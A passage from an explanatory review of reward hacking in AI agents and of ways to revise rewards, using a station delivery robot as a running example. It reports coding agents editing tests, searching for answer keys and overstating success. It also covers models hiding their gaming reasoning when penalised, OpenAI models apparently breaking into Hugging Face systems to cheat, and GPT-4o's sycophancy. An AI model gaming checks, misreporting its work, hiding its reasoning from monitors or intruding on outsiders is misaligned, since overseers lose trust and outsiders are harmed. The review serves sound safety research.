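| Early version of MirrorCode, run by METR | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to in about 80% of attempts |
| SWE-bench Pro, audited by the company Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Looked up a known answer in 63% of its successes |

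*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how AI evaluations fail, argues against pooling such numbers into one rate, because an attempt is different from a success and a model that can read the scoring code has more opportunity to exploit it. On this view, a sound report states what counts as one case, whether the agent could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.

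Agents often look for shortcuts even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard repair tasks in a sandbox with no internet connection and no trace of the official fix. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway. Many first tried to solve the task honestly, and when they got stuck they searched the project's version history, then its raw storage, and finally the rest of the disk. The searches clustered on the hardest tasks. Gui chose tasks likely to provoke gaming, and some of the commands counted as searches, such as listing installed libraries, also occur in ordinary debugging, so the study is better evidence about when models start looking than about how often they do so in normal work.

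Researchers disagree about whether more capable models game more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with a visible set of tests and a hidden set that combined the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for smaller models. Rogero reports that Cursor found that gaming generally rose with capability, except among GPT models, while results on another benchmark showed the same pattern, except among Claude models. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict how often models game, although their methods have grown more elaborate.

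Training has a clearer effect, at least in small comparisons. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6% of the tasks, while R1-Zero, a model from the same family trained with much more reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive, since it covers only one family of models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning matter too. A very small share of demonstrations that gamed the test was enough to teach the habit to models that otherwise resisted it. A company that trains its assistant on old chat logs should therefore check them for complaints that staff closed without solving. Further reinforcement learning probably won't remove the habit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in small grid worlds built for safety research and found that it didn't correct the failures.

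### Whether the habit spreads

An agent that learns to game a coding test may also become worse at keeping other rules, which would be more worrying than the gaming itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on examples of low-stakes gaming. The models then gamed new environments in new ways, and some also misbehaved more broadly.

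Rogero describes a larger effect that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Models that learned to game their training tasks became far more likely to deceive, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from complex tasks, so a designer who only chatted with the model would have concluded that the problem was gone.

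Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found many in which the agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them. In this case, gaming a test led directly to breaking a norm that protects outsiders.

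Most of these results start with coding tasks, where a program can check the answer and a loophole is easy to define. *Countdown-Code* lists the spread of gaming beyond code as an open question, so it's uncertain whether an assistant that learns to flatter a lenient courtesy judge would also start misreporting deliveries. But the Anthropic result gives the company a reason to fix the judge even if the flattery seems harmless.

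### Remedies and their measured effects

The best-measured remedies come from small simulations. Osei trained a second version of the dirt-hiding cleaning robot, with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt with a rug or ended a run still carrying dirt. The first robot had covered two patches of dirt and disposed of none, while the second covered none and disposed of two out of four. A sensor that counted clean-looking squares gave both robots a score of 23, so this proxy could not distinguish them.

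In that world the penalised acts account for the whole gap between the proxy and the truth. Each patch that stops looking dirty has either reached the bin or triggered the penalty, so over a run:

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true reward} + \text{penalised acts}$$

The figures were 2 = 0 + 2 for the first robot and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second. A hard cap of $K$ penalised acts would therefore guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus $K$. Osei didn't test the cap and used only one room layout. The penalised robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The penalty may not have been enough without those demonstrations, because in an earlier version the robot drifted back towards its old performance when training overwrote them.

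Osei's constraint worked on exploits that somebody had already seen. Singha compared methods on a harder problem, in which a 10-by-10 grid had three traps that paid a misleading reward. These are the results from the last 100 practice runs:

| Method | Visits to traps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 4,290 | 166 |
| Constrained learning | 4,301 | 166 |
| Small policy changes only | 4,359 | 169 |
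| Discounting uncertain reward | 274 | 1.2 |

Constrained learning didn't help, because a constraint restricts only the behaviour it specifies. Limiting the size of each policy change didn't help either, because many small changes can add up to a large departure from good behaviour.

The successful method is Singha's discount for disagreement, which scores each action like this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

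Here $\mu$ is the average estimate of the action's value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the ratings, and the other symbols are weights. The average reward fell along with the trap visits, mostly because the agent had been getting reward from the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10, so with an average of 1.2 it is not clear how often the agent reached it.

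Singha's guarantees for the formula assume that $\mu$ is positive, but costs can make it negative. If the delivery robot values going through the queue at −10 and the denominator is 2, the score becomes −5, so uncertainty makes the route look better. Adding a constant to every step would make the numbers positive, but it can also make the robot drive in circles. The designer would therefore have to subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of dividing.

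Another remedy is to keep the agent close to a trusted policy throughout. The designer adds a penalty for behaving differently from, say, the human couriers. A common choice is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If 10% of couriers cut through the queue, and cutting through saves 8 seconds, the policy with the lowest total cost satisfies:

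$$\frac{P(\text{through})}{P(\text{round})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\; e^{8/\beta}$$

The robot cuts through on 86% of trips if $\beta = 2$, on 23% if $\beta = 8$, and on 14% if $\beta = 20$. Raising $\beta$ therefore limits the damage from a missing norm but can't supply the norm, since the robot never becomes more courteous than the couriers. A large $\beta$ also prevents the robot from improving on the couriers in any other way.

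Pan and colleagues instead used a trusted policy to detect gaming after training. Their detectors measured how far a new policy's actions were from those of a small, well-behaved agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gets 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89% depending on the task, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A large distance from a trusted policy is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a small distance is weak evidence that the new policy isn't gaming.

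The easiest remedy for language models is to tell them not to cheat, but the results are uneven. *Reward Hacking* reports that such an instruction cut the rate at which Claude Mythos Preview gamed impossible coding tasks from 37.5% to 20.0%. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer screen, a similar instruction cut its rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. In a test that METR published in 2025, which Rogero reproduces, the model tested gamed the task 80% of the time, both with no instruction and when asked not to cheat. Asking it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

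Closing loopholes also reduces gaming, although some agents look for ways round the fix. Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable. A model that games the task is then following instructions, so it is less likely to learn that breaking them is rewarded. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research found situations in which the bad behaviour returned. Because the method allows gaming during training, it protects the model's other behaviour more than it protects the norm that the proxy was meant to enforce.

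### Signs that a reviewer can look for

Someone checking an agent for proxy gaming can look for these signs:

- **The scores separate.** The proxy keeps rising while an independent measure, such as a monthly survey of passengers, stays flat or falls.
- **Hidden tests go worse than visible ones.** The robot behaves well in the halls used for training and badly in halls that the designer held back.
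- **Behaviour changes suddenly.** A larger network or a longer training run brings a new habit along with a jump in the score.
- **Exceptions become common.** Passengers wave the robot through far more often than they wave human couriers through, or the tram is late mostly at profitable stops.
- **The agent acts on the measurement.** It covers a sensor, edits a test, searches for the answer key or stays where the cameras can't see it.
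- **Trouble clusters on hard cases.** The worst conduct occurs on trips where the way round is longest, which an average over all trips would hide.
- **The reasoning mentions the grader.** Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of them openly discuss how to fool a test.

Thoughts about gaming in a model's reasoning are a useful sign only while developers don't train the model against them. Rogero describes an OpenAI experiment in which penalising models for such thoughts taught them to hide the thoughts and keep gaming. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because developers can catch open misbehaviour. But it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

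## Reviewing behaviour and revising the cost

Suppose the station manager reports that the delivery robot has started cutting through queues in the evening. The cost function may be wrong, the planning software may be at fault, or the designer may have misunderstood what passengers object to. Most designers respond by trial and error. They change the reward, retrain the agent, watch what it does and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the process its joking name, "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

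### The revision loop

A more careful version of the process has six steps:

1. Collect runs. Record ordinary trips as well as the ones people complained about, along with what the robot sensed and the cost it gave to each route it considered.
2. Find breaches. Software can search the records for known problems, but people should also watch a random sample, because software finds only the breaches that somebody has defined.
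3. Decide what is at fault.
4. Change one thing.
5. Retest on the new case and on all the old ones.
6. Record what changed and why.

In step 3, the designer picks a trip that contains a breach, describes what the robot should have done instead, and adds up the cost of each under the current function.

| What the designer finds | Where the fault lies | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The breach has the higher cost, but the robot did it anyway | The optimiser, such as a planner that missed the better route or a policy with too little training | The planner or the training |
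| The breach has the lower cost | The cost function | A term or a weight |
| The people affected disagree with the designer about what counts as a breach | The designer's understanding of the norm | The description of the norm, and then the cost |
| The total worked out by hand differs from the total in the robot's log | The sensors or the software that detects events | The measurement |

This step comes before raising a penalty. If the planner's search never included the route round the queue, a higher penalty for crossing won't make it find that route, and may distort the robot's behaviour elsewhere.

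Step 4 is there so that the designer can learn from the result. If they raise the penalty and install a new planner in the same week, and the crossings stop, they won't know which change to keep. (If people are in danger, the company should stop the robot first and investigate afterwards.)

### Two revisions of the queue penalty

Reviewers look at 200 evening trips and find 14 on which the robot cut through a queue. On all 14, a barrier had lengthened the way round to 40 seconds. Going round therefore had a cost of 40, while cutting through had a cost of only 30, including the penalty of 20, so the optimiser was working correctly when it chose to cut through.

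Before deciding whether to raise the penalty above 30, the designer talks to passengers, and most say they would happily have let the robot through if it had asked. The designer had misunderstood the norm as well as setting the wrong cost. The designer had written the norm as "don't cross the queue", but the passengers' norm was closer to "don't cross without asking".

In the first revision, the robot can stop and ask people to let it pass, which takes 3 seconds. Crossing with permission adds no penalty. In the hall with the barrier, asking and crossing now has a cost of 13, and the robot does what passengers wanted.

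Then the designer retests the original hall, where the way round takes 18 seconds. The robot asks the queue to part there too, because 13 is less than 18. The designer meant asking permission to be an exception, but the robot would now ask every queue in the station, even with open floor a few metres away, which is a mild form of norm avoidance.

The second revision adds a cost for each request, whether or not people agree to it, since being asked to move is a disturbance in itself. The designer sets this cost at 10. It has to be above 5, or the robot will still ask when the way round takes 18 seconds, and below 17, or crossing without asking will have a lower total cost than asking.

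| Cost function | Way round takes 18 s | Way round takes 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Goes round (18) | Crosses without asking (30) |
| First revision | Asks and crosses (13) | Asks and crosses (13) |
| Second revision | Goes round (18) | Asks and crosses (23) |

If the designer had retested only the hall that prompted the complaint, the first revision would have looked like a complete success. The second may also have problems. It makes the robot ask whenever the way round takes more than 23 seconds, but nobody has checked whether passengers think a 25-second detour is a good enough reason to ask. A hall with a detour of that length is a sensible next test.

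### How experts revise rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with experience in the field, mostly graduate students, design reward functions this way for an hour each.

The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the algorithms, but 97% of participants added hints to theirs.

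Just over half (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to express the task, which means that an agent maximising it would do something else. Most of the submitted functions (83%) worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
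| **Fed** | −0.35 | 1 |

With these numbers, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns about 0.3 per step, while an agent that walks to distant food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 on every step back.

This participant had judged each situation by how good it was in itself, as 83% of the group did at some point. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same mistake is easy to make when revising a cost after a complaint, because the complaint is about one moment but the robot optimises over a whole trip.

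Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one learning setup and fail in another, which they call *overfitting*. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.07).

The participants overfitted too. Twenty-two of them had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a version that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded version kept agents fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 practice runs, while the submitted version kept them fed for only 1,031. The submitted version may have done better with the participant's own settings, but a company could lose that advantage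 if it later changed its learning algorithm, even if it kept the same reward.

The study's advice is to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a training setting. The delivery company would keep one cost function for judging trips and another for training the robot. Engineers could adjust the training function freely but would change the judging function only when a review found that it misrepresented the norm. The study used a single simple task with a known right answer, so it probably understates how often people go wrong with a norm like queuing, where designers have no such clear answer to check against.

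### Choosing where to look for failures

If a company waits for complaints, its mistakes affect people before it learns about them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed software that searches during development for situations that could expose flaws in the reward function. Like inverse reward design, it treats each reward function the designer writes as evidence about the true objective. It then picks the next environment to show the designer, who revises the reward to work there too.

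The software picks the environment $M$ from which it expects to learn most about the true weights $w$:

$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \tilde{w}_M)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $\tilde{w}_M$ is the reward the designer would write after seeing $M$. Suppose the true penalty for crossing a queue is equally likely to be 5, 15, 25 or 35, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. The designer looks at a hall and picks a penalty that makes the robot behave well there, so the software can infer only whether the robot should cross in that hall.

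| Extra time to go round | Penalties for which the robot should cross | Information expected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 20 s | 5 and 15 | 1 bit |
| 50 s | All four | 0 bits |

The hall with the 20-second detour is the most useful test because knowing what the robot should do there rules out half of the possible penalties. The hall with the longest detour doesn't help identify the right penalty, since the robot should cross there whichever one is right. Even a hall that is difficult to drive through can be a poor test of the cost function.

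He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, rewards improved faster than when the software picked environments at random or picked the most crowded ones. In one of the revealing environments, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the current reward led to a crash.

They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The rewards produced with their method led to the fewest violations across seven kinds, such as collisions and leaving the road. Some of the environments that the experts rated as the best edge cases involved none of the seven, for example when the car only just avoided a collision, so a search for known violations would have missed them.

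The method needs a large collection of simulated environments that resemble the places where the agent will work. It can propose a hall with a street musician only if someone has put street musicians into the simulator. It also has to solve many planning problems for each proposal, which is practical for a simple driving model but much harder for agents that need long training.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

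Even when a review finds the right situation, the designer still has to work out which number to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates that step with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the reward that the designer wrote and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

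In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward. It pairs that policy's trajectories with trajectories from a reference policy, such as an older version of the robot, and asks people which trajectory in each pair is better. A neural network then learns the correction by minimising a loss with three parts:

- The first part is high when the corrected reward disagrees with people's choices.
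- The second applies to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. It penalises any correction to either trajectory, so that the repair leaves sound parts of the reward alone.
- The third applies to pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. It penalises corrections to the trajectory people preferred, which pushes the network to lower the reward of the worse trajectory instead.

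Suppose the delivery robot's original reward counts only time, so going through the queue scores 8 higher than going round, but people prefer the robot to go round. The network could correct the ranking by adding more than 8 to the route round the queue or by subtracting more than 8 from the route through it. The third part of the loss favours subtracting, so the network in effect learns a penalty for crossing the queue. A penalty is usually safer than a bonus, because the robot might find a way to collect a bonus over and over.

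This assumes that flawed rewards are mostly too generous to bad behaviour. In case that assumption is wrong, the software gradually reduces the weight of the second and third parts, so that the comparisons eventually determine the outcome.

The paper tested the method on four simulated tasks from the earlier work by Pan and colleagues: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling traffic, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. It compared the method with several others, including some that learn a reward from scratch. After two rounds of repair, the repaired rewards were already well ahead on three tasks and tied with one of the from-scratch methods on traffic control. By the end, they matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. The resulting policies also outperformed the reference policies, some of which were poor.

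In these tests, a program rather than people generated the comparisons. It used the true reward and added some random errors, so the results don't account for passengers who misjudge a video or disagree with each other. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse. A company that repairs its cost function and later trains the robot for longer therefore needs to review the robot's behaviour again.

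### Language models that revise rewards

Language models can now run most of the loop. A model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. Other software trains a policy on each one and reports the results, which the model uses to write better rewards. In one round of a method called Eureka, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best led to success on 89% of attempts and the worst on none.

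Researchers have proposed many refinements of this process. To find out which ones help, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD that runs different methods under the same conditions. It tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly improved results:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest during training, instead of the last one
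- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model
- ranking rewards by how often the trained policy succeeds at the task
- letting the model see its last four rounds

The researchers themselves came up with many of the choices that didn't clearly help. Gains also shrank with extra rounds, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms and rarely redesigned the reward. That would be a serious weakness for the delivery robot, whose first revision needed a new action and a new idea of the norm.

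The researchers then checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Each simulated task comes with a *reference reward*, written by the task's designers and not shown to the language model. Of 67 trained policies for simulated humanoid robots, 9 scored more than 75% of the maximum reference reward. Two raters watched the recordings and judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed wildly when they were supposed to be walking or crawling. The reference reward was part of the problem, since simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well.

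In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Both raters co-wrote the paper, so this is a small and informal test, but flailing is easy to recognise. They agreed less about manner in general, with scores that correlated at 0.54 on whether a robot had completed its task naturally, compared with 0.83 on whether it had completed the task at all. Courtesy is mostly a matter of manner. A language model that revises the robot's cost function to speed up deliveries could make the robot less courteous with every round unless the feedback covers courtesy.

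Some methods use a second model to judge the recordings, but a recording may not show what the model has to judge. In the BIRD study, such a model scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and nobody noticed until people watched them. In the station, a model given only footage from the robot's forward camera can't judge how the people behind the robot reacted.

### When regular updates are guaranteed to help

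Besides their theorems on the losses from over-optimising a proxy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when regular updates to the proxy prevent those losses. In this version of their model, a person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and can either switch the robot off or give it a new but still incomplete proxy.

Updating the proxy does not by itself guarantee a good outcome. Between two updates, the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. If the person has to plan for the worst case, the best choice is to switch the robot off at once.

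The guarantee needs an *efficient* robot, one that reduces things outside the proxy only to free resources for things inside it. It also depends on what the person puts in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute $s_i$ as:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

$U$ is the total value to the person and $C$ measures the use of limited resources, so sensitivity is the value gained per unit of resource. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small change that raises the proxy also raises the total value. Repeatedly updating the proxy this way keeps raising the total value, as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

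In the earlier example, the squares of speed, safety, quiet and courtesy can add up to at most 100. The sensitivity of each is $1/(2s_i)$, so the lowest of the four has the highest sensitivity. If speed and safety are at 2 and quiet and courtesy are at 6.8, the sensitivities are 0.25 for the first pair and about 0.07 for the second. A proxy made up of speed and safety is then the right one until all four reach 5 and the total reaches its maximum of 20.

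The guarantee can also stop holding early. Suppose speed, safety and quiet are all at 4.5 and courtesy is at 6.3, for a total of 19.8. The proxy can include only two attributes, so it must leave out one of the three scarcest. The robot might then sacrifice that one instead of courtesy, and the total would fall.

If the robot can leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, the designer can do better still by building the proxy from the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities. In the example, the robot would trade courtesy for speed until both were at about 5.5, which raises the total to 19.9. Repeating this with new pairs leads to the best possible outcome. But keeping everything else unchanged is very hard in practice, because nobody has a full list of what to leave alone.

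For the delivery company, these results support reviewing often and asking each time what people currently lack most. If an update to 40 robots can annoy a whole station in a day, a quarterly survey is too slow.

### Revisions after release

Public records show how some companies have revised norms in systems already in use. US carmakers must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, when they recall vehicles, even if the repair is only a software update.

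According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla programmed its driver-assistance software to let cars pass through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. This rolling-stop feature worked only when seven conditions held, including that the driver had switched it on, the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla released the feature in October 2020 and decided in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars.

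The software worked as its designers intended, so the fault lay in their understanding of the norm. Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and Tesla had in effect encoded that custom, with safeguards, but the law makes no exception for it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, so reviewers looking only for harm would have found nothing wrong in the 15 months it was in use.

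Removing the rule didn't end incomplete stops. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas whose software could behave unsafely around junctions. The regulator's examples included failing to come to a complete stop. The cause may have been different, but a test suite that kept the old case would have checked for this failure.

Waymo's school-bus recall involved a conflict between two norms. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the flashing ends. Waymo's driverless cars also had features to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights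 were still flashing, because their software classified them as blocking it.

The features for keeping out of the way existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour. The mistaken priority was already there, and a change to a different part of the software exposed it. So a designer needs to retest every norm after any update, even one that doesn't change the cost function. It is unclear from the report whether the priority came from a programmed rule or from training.

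Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix gave staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the regulator opened its investigation because of a news story, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. Five of them came after Waymo told the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the fix, but that can't explain another violation on 1 December, which CBT News reports. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later opened an investigation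 that covers the earlier incidents and another in Austin on 12 January. Fixing one cause of a breach doesn't necessarily stop the breach, so the company has to keep counting violations after a fix.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Waymo cars drove at speed into construction zones on freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones by driving between the cones that closed off a lane. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. This report also leaves open whether training or a programmed rule set the priority.

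Waymo's first repair dealt with the cases the company had seen, but the next failures happened in a different way. In June the company updated 3,871 cars. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Changing several things at once makes it harder to learn which one helped, but it was a reasonable choice with workers on the road. Slowing the car also reduces the harm when recognition fails again.

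In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that, when training the update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

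Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy, since it asked the people being flattered. The delivery company would make the same mistake if it judged a new cost function by the ratings of customers who had just received their parcels quickly.

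### Reward reports

Someone who revises a cost function two years later will need to know why it contains a value of 10. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording such reasons in a *reward report*, which documents what a system optimises, which alternatives the designers considered and what would make them reconsider. The reports are also meant for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups, so that outsiders can audit a design choice or challenge it in court.

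Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a template with six sections. The right-hand column shows what the delivery company might write.

| Section | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system and when this reward applies | The delivery company; third version, from 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Quick delivery without disturbing queues; a monthly passenger survey that stays out of the cost |
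| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | Passengers and station staff; a phone number on the robot |
| Implementation | How the designers built and measured the reward | Why a crossing costs 20 and a request costs 10 |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | Results for the halls with 18-second and 40-second detours |
| System maintenance | When to review, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Every three months, or at once after five complaints in a week |

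The survey stays out of the cost so that it can serve as an independent check.

The template also covers changes that the system causes in its surroundings, which Gilbert and colleagues call *exogenous feedback*. Passengers might learn to leave a gap in the queue whenever they see the robot coming. The crossing count would fall to zero and the cost function would seem to be working, although people were now making way for the robot. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing how people queue now with how they queued before the robot arrived.

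As an example, the researchers wrote a report for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve through user feedback. Writing it raised questions that a description of the model alone would leave out, such as how often Meta would retrain it, which outputs would lead the company to take it offline, and who could veto its operation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the same approach suits any system that takes in new data after release, even if its designers don't think of it as reinforcement learning. These examples show what a report can contain, but they don't test whether teams that keep one make fewer mistakes.

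A reward report differs from other documentation mainly in its log of changes. The entry for the robot's second revision should state that the cost of a request had to lie between 5 and 17, and that this range assumes a request takes 3 seconds. If engineers later shorten the robot's message to 1 second, asking takes 2 seconds less and the range moves to between 7 and 19. A cost of 10 would still work, but with a cost of 6 the robot would again ask every queue to part.
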